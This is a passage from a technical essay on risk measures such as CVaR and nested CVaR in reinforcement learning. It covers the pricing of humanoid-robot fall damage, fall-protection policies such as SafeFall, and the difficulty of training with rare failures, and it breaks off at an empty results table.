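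| Treatment | Chance of death | Static, 5% | Nested, 5% | Static, 2% | Nested, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25% | 0.43 | 1 | 0.475 | 1 |
| Second | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At $\alpha = 2\%$, static CVaR favours the treatment with 25 times as many deaths, because that treatment's ordinary bad outcomes are slightly milder. Nested CVaR treats a bad first stage as certain because its 5% probability exceeds $\alpha$, and then does the same for the second stage.

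Minimizing nested CVaR doesn't always select the action with the smaller chance of catastrophe. In the earlier comparison of two corridors, nested CVaR assigned a lower risk to the corridor with fifty slippery patches than to the one with a single ledge, even though the robot fell more often on the patches. Du and colleagues conclude that static CVaR suits finance and nested CVaR suits safety-critical tasks, but they base this on an example where nested CVaR does favor the action with the smaller chance of catastrophe.

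### When running costs make nested CVaR infinite

Nested CVaR behaves very differently when each step has a cost. Suppose a step costs 1 and the task finishes with probability $f$ after each one. The nested CVaR $V$ has to satisfy

$$V=1+\min\!\left(1,\frac{1-f}{\alpha}\right)V.$$

If $1-f\ge\alpha$, nested CVaR treats continuing as certain at every step and is therefore infinite. At $\alpha=5\%$, it is finite only if the chance of finishing at each step, $f$, is above 95%. At $f=97\%$, it is 2.5, compared with an average cost of 1.03. At $f=90\%$, it is infinite, although the task takes only 1.1 steps on average.

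Su and colleagues use this kind of example to contradict a theorem by Ahmadi and colleagues that nested CVaR and EVaR are finite as long as every policy has some chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. The proof uses the ordinary probability that the agent has not yet reached the goal, but CVaR can raise that probability by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. A stronger assumption can repair the result. On a grid, for example, nested CVaR is finite if the agent can always choose a move that brings it closer to the goal with a probability above $1-\alpha$.

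The method can still produce useful policies when the values are finite. Ahmadi and colleagues planned routes for a simulated rover on a grid of 200 cells, then shifted some obstacles at random and ran each policy 100 times. The rover collided in 58% of runs when the policy minimised expected cost, 21% when it minimised nested CVaR at a tail level of 0.7, and 15% at 0.3. Nested EVaR at 0.3 gave 12%, which is too close to 15% to distinguish with 100 runs. A collision had a cost of only 5, compared with 1 for an ordinary move, and they didn't test whether minimising expected cost with a higher collision cost would have worked as well.

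### Why static CVaR needs a memory

Majumdar and Pavone base their argument for nested measures on time consistency, which static CVaR violates. *Practicality of Nested Risk Measures for Dynamic Electric Vehicle Charging* (2016) summarizes this property as requiring that an agent that will later prefer one stream of costs also prefer it today if the costs until then are identical.

Suppose the inspection robot is delayed by 10 minutes in the first half of its round on 10% of nights, and not at all on the others. In the second half it can take a slow corridor, which always delays it by 4 minutes, or a shortcut, which causes no delay on 90% of nights and a 15-minute delay on the other 10%. The table shows the static CVaR of the total delay at $\alpha=5\%$.

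| Plan for the second half | CVaR in minutes |
|---|---|
| Always the slow corridor | 14 |
| Always the short cut | 17 |
| Short cut if on time, slow corridor if late | 15 |
| Slow corridor if on time, short cut if late | 13 |

The best plan depends on the earlier delay, even though the robot is in the same place with the same options. But if a late robot recalculates the 5% CVaR using only the remaining delay, it gets 4 for the corridor and 15 for the short cut, so it abandons the plan and takes the corridor. This raises the CVaR for the whole round from 13 to 14.

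The plan makes sense because a late night is already a bad one. Late nights are 10% of all nights and the tail is 5%, so the tail contains the worst half of the late nights. A late robot should therefore use a tail level of 50%, at which the short cut has a CVaR of 3 minutes. A robot that is on time should use a level of 0, which is the worst case.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) also describes static CVaR as a nested measure whose tail level changes with past outcomes. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that these changing levels are hard to derive in practice.

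Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) state in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* that, for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the total reward, the agent needs to know only its current state and the reward so far. A designer can add this running total to the state and then use ordinary planning methods, but the state space becomes much larger. If the only loss is a fixed one at failure, the agent doesn't need the running total.

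Memory can also lead to strange behaviour. Baier and colleagues note that an agent that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance has to minimise its further reward once it has collected enough, because another good result would raise the variance too much.

Few risk measures avoid the conflict between static and nested versions. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) cites proofs that only entropic risk satisfies a recursion like the Bellman equation. However, entropic risk isn't coherent. Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss, only the mean and the worst case can be both static and nested.

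Time consistency is also less of an advantage than it sounds. Shapiro and Li show that one can construct later risk measures that make almost any policy time-consistent, provided that no other policy is uniformly better. A time-consistent agent can also be excessively cautious. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent with nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5. If that loss required three unlucky steps in a row, each with probability 10%, its true probability would be 0.1%, but nested CVaR would treat it as certain.

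### One agent over time and many agents at once

An expected value is an average over many copies of an agent, but an owner may have a single robot that has to work for years. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over time for one agent. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), argues that expected reward is a poor objective when the two averages differ.

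Their main example is a coin-toss game. An agent starts with 100 and wins 50% of its stake on heads or loses 40% on tails. If it stakes everything on each toss, its expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But a head and a tail together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so its typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss. After two tosses the possible amounts are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average is 110.25, although three of the four outcomes are below 100. Over time the average depends increasingly on a tiny number of extremely lucky agents.

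If the agent stakes a fraction $F$ of its wealth, the expected logarithm of its wealth grows per toss by

$$\tfrac12\log(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12\log(1-0.4F).$$

This is largest at $F=0.25$, where typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per toss. Gamblers and investors know this rule as the Kelly criterion.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained agents on this game with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and ran each policy 100 times, for 1,000 tosses each time.

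| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in wealth after a learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first policy's mean rose to about 48,000 with a million runs, because the larger sample included more of the lucky ones.

The designer doesn't need to know the rules of the game, because the algorithm learns the transformation from a recorded run. It estimates the variance $v(u)$ of the next change when wealth is $u$, then computes $h(x)=\int_0^x du/\sqrt{v(u)}$. After this transformation, changes have about the same variance at every level of wealth. In the coin game, the size of a change is proportional to wealth, so $1/\sqrt{v(u)}$ is proportional to $1/u$, and its integral is a logarithm. If rewards add up, as they do when a robot reads gauges,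 the variance doesn't depend on the total so far. The transformation is then a straight line, and the agent still maximises expected reward.

The tutorial describes two alternatives. *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective. The other method makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it experiences how gains and losses compound. All three methods beat standard training on the coin game, but researchers have otherwise tried them only on fairly simple tasks.

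### What this argument adds when failure is absorbing

The tutorial's other example is closer to the inspection robot. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed.

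The average per trip is misleading here because it leaves out the deliveries lost after a robot is destroyed, which expected total reward takes into account. Over $n$ trips, the direct route earns $8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n)$ on average and the safe route earns $80n$, so the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards. The policy with the highest expected total takes the safe route until 11 trips remain, then switches to the direct one. Ordinary expected reward therefore works well in this example, as long as the designer sets the horizon to the robot's whole working life.

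Baumann and colleagues list absorbing failures among the things that break ergodicity. But a process that always ends in the same absorbing state is ergodic under their weaker definition, which compares the average over time with the average over many runs only in the long run. On the direct route, the crowd eventually destroys every robot, so one robot's average reward over time and the average reward over many robots both tend to zero.

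The long-run average favours a perfectly safe route over the direct one. But if every route has some risk, they all have a long-run average of zero, whether the chance of destruction is 1% per trip or one in a million. Sheng and Baumann avoid this by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out absorbing failures. The 2023 paper did test its learned transformation on a task with an absorbing failure, balancing a pole on a cart, where the episode ends if the pole drops. The transformation improved only slightly on standard training.

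The logarithm works in the coin game because even an agent that stakes everything keeps 60% of its wealth after a loss. But if an accident can reduce wealth to zero, the logarithm of that outcome is minus infinity, so the agent can't compare policies that all carry some chance of ruin. An infinite penalty for failure causes the same problem.

A designer can keep the value finite by adding a small constant $c$ to wealth before taking the logarithm. For an agent with a wealth of 100, ruin then lowers the logarithm by $\log\frac{100+c}{c}$, which is 4.6 for $c=1$ and 73.7 for $c=10^{-30}$. If offered a gamble that doubles its wealth with probability 99% and ruins it otherwise, the agent accepts with $c=1$ and refuses with $c=10^{-30}$, so choosing $c$ sets a failure penalty.

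## Pricing physical damage to a robot

Most of the examples so far gave every fall the same loss. Damage from real falls ranges from a scratched shell to a robot permanently unable to walk, and the designer has to estimate what it costs before choosing a penalty or a risk measure.

### What a fall costs

The cost includes repair or replacement, downtime, lost experience, and harm to people or property.

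Replacement prices are the easiest to find. Unitree lists its G1, the humanoid used in most of the studies below, at $13,500 before tax and shipping, with an eight-month warranty. The American reseller RobotLAB offers 23 versions of the G1 for $17,990 to $83,900, depending on the computer, the number of joints and the hands, so the same fall can destroy several times as much value on one version as on another.

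McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives a rough guide to repair costs. Actuators, the motors that move the joints, account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, sensors for 10 to 20%, and structural components for only 5 to 10%. A cracked housing is therefore cheap to repair, but a fall that ruins many actuators is close to a write-off.

Downtime depends little on the price of the broken part. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a commercial robot has to stop working and wait for repair whichever component breaks. While the inspection robot is out of service, someone has to walk its round, which costs 100 euros a night. A three-week repair therefore adds 2,100 euros, even if the part costs 50.

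Suppose a fall breaks part $i$ with probability $q_i$, the part costs $C_i$, and any breakage causes downtime that costs $K$. If the breakages are independent, the expected cost of the fall is

$$\sum_i q_iC_i+K\Big(1-\prod_i(1-q_i)\Big).$$

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of breaking a 2,000-euro camera and, independently, a 20% chance of breaking a 3,000-euro hand. If any breakage also adds a fixed cost of $K=2{,}100$ euros, charged once even if both parts break, the expected cost is 200 + 600 + 588 = 1,388 euros. The last term is $K$ times the 28% chance that at least one part breaks.

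A robot that is still learning also loses the experience it would have gathered during the repair. It keeps the data it saved before the fall, so this loss grows with the length of the repair and is zero for a robot with a fixed policy. New parts may also behave slightly differently from the old ones, in which case the policy needs some retraining.

Harm to others is the hardest part to price. According to *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026), standard vehicle, property and liability insurance doesn't usually cover the risks of humanoid robots. Insurers have started to sell special policies. The Korean newspaper report *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장* (이, 2026) describes a Japanese policy, on sale from November 2026, that covers both repairs and compensation when a malfunctioning robot harms someone else. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*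 (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports on what its sellers call Britain's first household policy for humanoids. Designers could eventually use premiums to estimate what a year of falls costs, although premiums also include the insurer's expenses and profit.

A limit on the probability of injuries is still easier to defend than a price for them. But such a limit is hard to keep with a humanoid, because switching the robot off doesn't make it safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that an abrupt stop can make the robot fall, and that it needs a working balance controller to stand still afterwards.

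### Repaired, impaired or written off

After a fall, the owner may repair the robot, keep using it damaged, or write it off. The table shows what each outcome costs if the inspection robot saves 100 euros a night and has 1,000 nights of work left.

| Outcome | Next state in the model | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired for 1,000 in 21 nights | normal operation, after a delay | 3,100 |
| Impaired, with 20% of gauges out of reach | operation with lower rewards | 20,000 |
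| Written off and replaced for 15,000 in 30 nights | normal operation, with a new robot | 18,000 |
| Written off without a replacement | absorbing state | 100,000 |

Damage is an absorbing state only when the robot is written off, and even then only for that robot, because the task can continue if the owner buys another. A rover on the Moon can't be replaced, so writing it off ends the task for its operators.

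A designer who ends the training episode at every fall and assigns no reward afterwards treats all falls like the last row. For a fall that needs a 3,100-euro repair, this overstates the loss by a factor of about 30. The designer could instead continue the episode after a simulated repair and subtract the repair cost and the missed rounds from the reward.

Keeping the impaired robot costs more than replacing it here because its losses continue for so long. With fewer than 900 nights left, keeping it would be cheaper.

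Damage also reduces a robot's value less if the robot can adapt. One of the Spirit rover's six wheels stopped turning in 2006, and its operators drove it backwards, dragging the wheel, for three more years before it got stuck. The dragged wheel uncovered silica-rich soil, which pointed to past water. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues showed that a six-legged robot could find a new way to walk within two minutes of damage to a leg. It had built a collection of about 13,000 gaits in simulation beforehand, so it only had to test a few promising ones. A designer should therefore value an impaired robot by what it can do once it has adapted.

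Damage can also build up invisibly. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly dropped robot joints onto concrete from one metre. Unprotected joints failed after around twenty drops. If the wear is even, each drop uses up about a twentieth of the joint's life, even though the joint still works after the first nineteen. A designer who counts only visible breakages would give those nineteen drops no penalty.

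### Measuring the tail of the damage

When damage varies between falls, the loss is graded again, and a tail measure can distinguish policies that fall equally often, though whether it does depends on the tail level. Suppose policies A and B both fall on 2% of rounds, with an average damage of 500 per fall. Under A, every fall causes damage of 500. Under B, 90% of falls cause damage of 100 and the other 10% cause damage of 4,100.

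| Tail level $\alpha$ | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 200 |
| 2% | 500 | 500 |
| 1% | 500 | 900 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 4,100 |

At $\alpha=5\%$, the tail contains every fall and some rounds without one, so CVaR is $pE[D]/\alpha$, where $p$ is the failure probability and $D$ the damage in a fall. It depends on $D$ only through its average. At $\alpha=1\%$, the tail contains only the worse half of the falls. For B, these are the 0.2% of rounds with damage of 4,100 and another 0.8% with damage of 100, so CVaR is 900. In general, when $\alpha<p$, CVaR is the average damage over the worst fraction $\alpha/p$ of falls.

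For CVaR to reflect more than the average severity of a fall, $\alpha$ must therefore be below the failure probability. This conflicts with the earlier advice to keep $\alpha$ above that probability so that CVaR responds to how often the robot falls. If B fell on 20% of rounds instead of 2%, and all the additional falls cost 100, its CVaR at 1% would still be 900.

It is better to set separate limits on the probability of failure and on a tail measure of the damage given a failure. For example, the designer could allow falls on at most 3% of rounds and require that the worst tenth of falls cost no more than 1,000 on average. Policy A passes because its worst tenth of falls average 500, while Policy B fails with an average of 4,100. The version that falls on 20% of rounds breaks the first limit.

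Banks divide credit risk in much the same way. They estimate the probability that a borrower defaults and the loss given default, which is the share of the outstanding loan that the bank won't recover. A loan of 1 million euros with a default probability of 2% and a loss given default of 45% has an expected loss of 9,000 euros. Regulators also require banks to estimate the loss given default for an economic downturn, because defaults and the losses they cause tend to rise together. Similarly, a faster robot usually falls more often and hits the ground harder. But a robot can fall again after a repair, so its owner has to count repeated failures.

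Measuring damage only among falls is flawed because extra gentle falls lower the measured severity. If B adds falls that cost 100 each until it falls on 3% of rounds, the average cost of its worst tenth of falls drops from 4,100 to 2,767. B would then meet a severity limit of 3,000 that it failed before adding these unnecessary falls.

The designer can prevent this by defining the tail as a fixed share of all rounds. A tenth of the permitted 3% is 0.3%, and at that tail level B has a CVaR of 2,767 with or without the extra falls. The two limits then apply to the failure probability and to the CVaR of damage at $\alpha=0.3\%$.

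Separating frequency from severity also saves computation. A designer can estimate the failure probability from ordinary rounds and the damage from simulations that start mid-fall, instead of waiting for the 2% of rounds in which the robot falls on its own.

### SafeFall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot to fall with less damage without changing its walking policy. A small neural network monitors the robot as it walks. When the network predicts an unavoidable fall, a second policy takes over to protect the hardware.

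The training data came from 81,920 simulated walks of a Unitree G1, each with up to three disturbances, such as a push, a slipping foot, sensor noise or a control delay. The predictor uses the robot's tilt, rotation speed, and joint positions and speeds. It also has a memory, so it can use earlier readings.

The hard part is deciding which moments to label as falling, because a stumble gradually becomes an unavoidable fall. If the robot hits the ground at time $T$, Meng and colleagues label everything before $2T/3$ as safe and only the last fraction of a second as falling. They exclude the ambiguous period in between from training.

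| Labelled as falling | False alarms, share of stable states | Average warning |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last third of the walk, no gap | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

(The text of the paper attributes the 0.41-second warning to the 0.1-second window, but the table of results gives it for 0.2 seconds.)

The predictor makes 50 judgements per second, so even these low false-alarm rates could cause frequent falls. At a rate of 0.06%, the robot would fall almost twice a minute if the errors were spread evenly and a single one triggered the protective policy. The errors probably cluster after disturbances, and the real robot had no false alarms when the researchers pushed it gently. Still, false alarms per hour of ordinary walking would be a more useful figure, because each one causes a fall.

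The protective policy receives penalties for overloaded joints, for excessive torque and for contact forces. With $F_i$ for the force on body part $i$ beyond the part's own weight, and $w_i$ for the part's vulnerability, the contact penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_iF_i+0.3\,\max_i w_iF_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of parts in contact. The average encourages the robot to spread the impact, and the maximum discourages a single hard blow. The weight is 1,000 for the most vulnerable parts, such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows.

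Meng and colleagues weight the force on each body part by the part's replacement cost and importance. The weights can't be actual prices, because one newton on the head counts as much as 2,000 on the torso, and a head doesn't cost 2,000 times as much. They act more like a ban on touching the ground with the head or hands. Among falls that avoid this contact, training favors the softest.

The robot trains first from random poses with simplified body shapes, then from states that the predictor classified as falls, with detailed shapes. Each episode lasts only 40 steps, from the start of the fall to the end of the impact, so the brief contact makes up a large part of the training data. Both stages together take about 280 hours on a graphics processor.

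Meng and colleagues then tested the policy on more than 5,000 simulated falls at speeds of up to 4 m/s. The table compares the results with those for a robot that kept trying to walk and one that switched its joints to damping, which lets them give way slowly.

| During the fall | Peak joint torque | Peak contact force | Head or hands hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking | 613 N·m | 4,036 N | 99% |
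| Damping | 304 N·m | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall | 132 N·m | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The paper's main results, 78.4% less torque and 68.3% less contact force, are relative to the walking robot. Compared with damping, a more realistic alternative, the reductions are 57% and 59%. Peak contact force still varies widely between falls, with a standard deviation of 1,008 N, so the average is a poor measure of the worst cases.

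In tests on a real G1, the robot was pushed from several sides, walked off a 30-centimetre platform and tripped at 3 m/s. Its peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22.1% lower than with damping. This reduction is much smaller than 68.3%, but the two figures use different measures and comparisons. The real result agrees fairly well with simulation, where the impulse was 18% lower than with damping.

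The protective policy also worked with a different walking style, halving the peak contact force compared with damping, although the predictor needed retraining. It isn't reliable on stairs or ledges, where the worst falls often happen.

### Aborting, landing softly and getting up

With SafeFall, the robot can either carry on or fall. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third policy, which abandons the current movement and tries to land on both feet. At every step of a humanoid's flip, one predictor estimates whether the robot can continue without falling in the next second, and another does the same for aborting. The robot continues if the first estimate is high enough, aborts if only the second is, and falls protectively if both are too low.

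Their results can be used to test judging the frequency and severity of falls separately. The table covers a simulated G1 attempting a front flip under heavy disturbances. The last column is the fall rate multiplied by the average peak force on the head in a fall.

| Backup | Flips completed | Falls | Head hits ground | Head force per fall | Head force per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 955 N | 362 N |
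| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1,076 N | 80 N |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 22 N | 9 N |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 29 N | 8 N |

A designer who looked only at the fall rate would choose the abort, and one who looked only at severity would choose the protective fall. If falls may occur in at most 30% of attempts, the full system is the one with the lowest severity. (Ju and colleagues report averages and medians, so the test uses the average instead of a tail measure.)

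The abort policy makes the robot much safer, but it also makes the average fall more severe, because it turns the milder failures into landings and leaves only the bad ones as falls. This is the reverse of the dilution problem, and another reason to measure severity over all attempts.

The choice also depends on which parts the designer prices. If the designer prices the peak force on any part except the feet, the same multiplication gives about 156 N per attempt for the abort alone and 530 N for the full system. The abort alone is better in that case, unless the head costs much more than everything else.

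Using only the protective fall raises the fall rate by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the share of completed flips by the same amount, because the predictor interrupts some flips that would have succeeded. With both backups, the robot loses one completed flip for about ten head impacts avoided.

On a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, the abort returned the robot to its feet in 17 of 19 trials. The protective fall shielded the head and hands in 12 of 16 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

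In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) chose much milder weights than SafeFall's: 1 for the pelvis and legs, 2 for the elbows, 3 for the shoulders and 4 for the head, based on damage they had seen on their own robot. In their simulated falls with equal weights, the median force on the robot's battery was 36 N, but in the worst 5% of falls it exceeded 3,322 N. Raising the battery's weight to 5 reduced these figures to 0 and 811 N. The median barely reflects the danger to the battery, so a tail measure is useful here.

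Padding reduces damage from falls without any learning. Wang and colleagues covered a 42-kilogram humanoid in a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. The unprotected robot had cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed actuators after one or two dynamic falls, while the padded robot took more than thirty without visible damage. Its cameras remained exposed, so it still needs a policy that protects its head.

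Some policies also get the robot back on its feet. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) uses one policy to prevent falls, soften them and stand back up. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a depth camera so that the robot can find support on stairs and uneven ground. In simulation, the robot recovered from 91% of falls. In real trials, a version without vision sometimes stood up after its upper body had hit the ground or the stairs in an unsafe way, so getting up doesn't prove that a fall did no damage.

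### Damage that the simulator leaves out

Ordinary robot simulators don't model damage, so a robot can land on its head with a force of 4,000 N and start the next episode intact. If the episode ends as soon as the robot loses its balance, the agent never receives data on the impact and can't learn to distinguish a hard fall from a soft one.

An agent can exploit a reward that leaves out physical damage. When Shi and colleagues rewarded a simulated G1 robot for bracing with its arms, it pushed them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. They switched to penalties for contact forces, torque, and joints that hit the end of their range. The robot then learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the impact over several joints.

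In their tests, a robot whose ordinary walking policy kept trying to walk as it fell had higher contact forces than one that passively held its default pose, although a robot with no torque in its joints did worst. Some of these tests started with a leg joint losing all its torque, so the protective policy also has to work on a robot that is already damaged.

Simulated forces need checking before they are used to penalize damage. When the simulated shapes of neighbouring body parts overlap, they can produce huge forces that don't exist in reality, so Meng and colleagues exclude those contacts. Strauch and colleagues cap forces at 10,000 N during training for a similar reason, but the agent then can't distinguish between impacts above the cap. Wang and colleagues checked their simulator by comparing the impacts in 1,300 simulated falls with the damage on scrapped robots, and the most heavily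 loaded areas matched.

Penalizing damage in the reward may still not be enough. Ju and colleagues trained a single policy to perform the flip with penalties for damage, and let its episodes continue through the fall. At the best penalty weight, the robot's head hit the ground in 24.0% of attempts, compared with 27.7% for the original policy. Larger weights disrupted training. A policy trained from scratch avoided the damage by not flipping or by not turning over properly. Separate policies for flipping and falling worked far better, probably because each was trained for only one goal.

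### Whether cheaper falls lead to more falls

A robot that minimises its expected cost can fall more often when each fall costs less. For example, if padding lowers the cost of a fall from 300 to 100, the inspection robot switches from the ramp to the stairs, where it falls twice as often. The switch is sensible as long as 100 is the full cost of a fall, because the expected cost of a trip drops from 20 to 14.

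But suppose each fall also does 150 worth of damage to other people's property, and the designer left that out. The true expected cost with padding is then 20 on the stairs and 19 on the ramp, so the robot is wrong to take the stairs. Insurance can lead to the same mistake if the designer counts only the part of the damage that the owner pays for.

Padding also protects the surroundings, though not always enough to offset more falls. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the maximum pressure on the floor by 42% and on a punching bag by 59%. If harm is proportional to pressure, a padded robot that falls twice as often as an unpadded one would do more total harm to the floor, but less to whatever its arm hits.

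Some researchers welcome the extra falls. Meng and colleagues hope that protection will allow more aggressive experiments, and Strauch and colleagues suggest that robots could one day fall on purpose to cross extreme terrain. By contrast, the final policy trained by Azulay and colleagues learned to keep the robot upright when nothing disturbs it, because they trained it from states in which the robot was already unstable. The demonstrations for their first policy had included deliberate falls.

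A designer who doesn't trust the price can also limit the probability of failure. With a limit of 3%, the robot stays on the ramp however low the price of a fall is set. If 100 is the full price, this limit adds a cost of 2 per trip.

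## Training with rare failures and testing the result

An untrained inspection robot may fall on a quarter of its rounds. At that rate, an algorithm that minimises CVaR can stop learning. A well-trained robot may fall on fewer than one round in a thousand, so a test of several hundred rounds may include no falls. The test can then give the same result for a robot that falls once in a thousand rounds as for one that falls once in a million.

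### Blindness to success

Policy gradient methods change a policy in small steps, making the actions from good episodes more likely and those from bad episodes less likely. The usual version for CVaR runs a batch of $N$ episodes, finds the loss $\hat q$ that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest, and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,Z_i\ge\hat q}(Z_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

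Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and the inner sum is the direction that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely. The algorithm moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction, in proportion to how far the episode's loss exceeds $\hat q$.

Suppose the batch has 400 rounds, $\alpha$ is 5%, and the robot falls in 100 of them, with a loss of 300 each time. The worst 20 rounds are all falls, so $\hat q=300$ and every weight $Z_i-\hat q$ is zero. The sum leaves out the 300 rounds without a fall, so the policy does not change. An exact gradient would be zero too, because CVaR equals the full loss at every failure probability above $\alpha$.

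Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem blindness to success and calculated how hard it is to escape. If the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes all have the same loss, and $\beta>\alpha$, the chance that the algorithm escapes within $n$ training steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

The algorithm can escape only if it draws a batch in which failures make up less than a fraction $\alpha$, although their true share is at least $\beta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, the chance of such a batch is at most $e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. After any other batch, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the chance is the same for the next batch. For the robot above, the chance of escaping within a million steps is at most about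 one in 80 million. A larger batch makes escape less likely because its failure rate tends to be closer to the true rate.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 at the target. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. The average loss to the guard is 6.4 points over all crossings but 76 over the worst 5%, so a longer path around the zone has the better CVaR. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of a batch's episodes, but none of these episodes contributed to the gradient. In most batches, the worst 5% of episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target and all had a return of −32.

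Even when the gradient isn't zero, the algorithm uses little of its data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that, in a batch of $N$ episodes, a CVaR constraint has an effective sample of only $\alpha N$. At $\alpha=0.1\%$, a batch of 20,000 episodes gives an effective sample of 20.

### Ways to keep learning

Greenberg and colleagues begin training at $\alpha=1$, where CVaR equals the mean, and lower $\alpha$ steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. This schedule alone taught the agent the short path, which has the better average return. They therefore added a sampler that learns which conditions lead to the worst returns and makes them more common in training, for example by posting the guard more often. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each episode by how likely its conditions really are. With the sampler alone, the agent failed to learn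 from its successful episodes, but the two changes together taught it the long path.

In a second test, a car followed an erratic leader that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At $\alpha=1\%$, standard CVaR training led to a worse CVaR than training on average return. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with average-return training. The method requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a public road.

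If all of a robot's falls have the same loss, gradually lowering $\alpha$ only raises the effective failure penalty. The gradient also vanishes again if $\alpha$ drops below the failure probability before the robot has improved enough. A designer can avoid this by minimising expected loss and raising the penalty directly.

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) object that an agent first trained on average return may get stuck with the policy it learns in that phase. Their method keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap $C$ as $C$. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if $C$ is the value at risk of the policy with the highest CVaR. The designer doesn't know this value, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches.

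Early in training, the estimated cap could drop to the return of a failure, which would make every episode count the same. Mead and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum cap slightly above the return of a policy that does nothing. If the inspection robot gets a return of −100 for staying on its charger and −300 for falling, the cap stays above −100, so a fall always counts as at least 200 worse than a good round.

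One test of Return Capping is a game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, 268 tokens, but the agent goes broke in 74% of games. Across the tests, Return Capping consistently achieved a better CVaR than the standard methods.

In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) observe that an agent often needs to be careful in only a few states. Their policy chooses in each state between a risk-neutral policy, which learns from all stored episodes, and an adjustable one, which learns from the CVaR gradient. In a maze with one square that gives a highly variable reward, the adjustable policy mattered only near the start, where the safe and risky paths separate. The inspection robot's task is similar,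 since the robot can walk normally once it has chosen the ramp. Luo and colleagues don't claim that the method suits tasks that require caution in almost every state.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, from 2026, uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the value at risk over all tail levels from 0 to $\alpha$. A neural network estimates these values for each state by bootstrapping, so it can learn from every step of every episode. The algorithm mixes the gradient from these estimates with the usual CVaR gradient, typically in equal parts. The experiments compare methods on a maze, a moon lander and a pole on a cart, with batches of only 20 episodes and ten training runs per method. In each task, one region adds large random rewards, and a cautious agent should avoid it.

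| Method | Maze, $\alpha=0.1$ | Moon lander, $\alpha=0.2$ | Pole on a cart, $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
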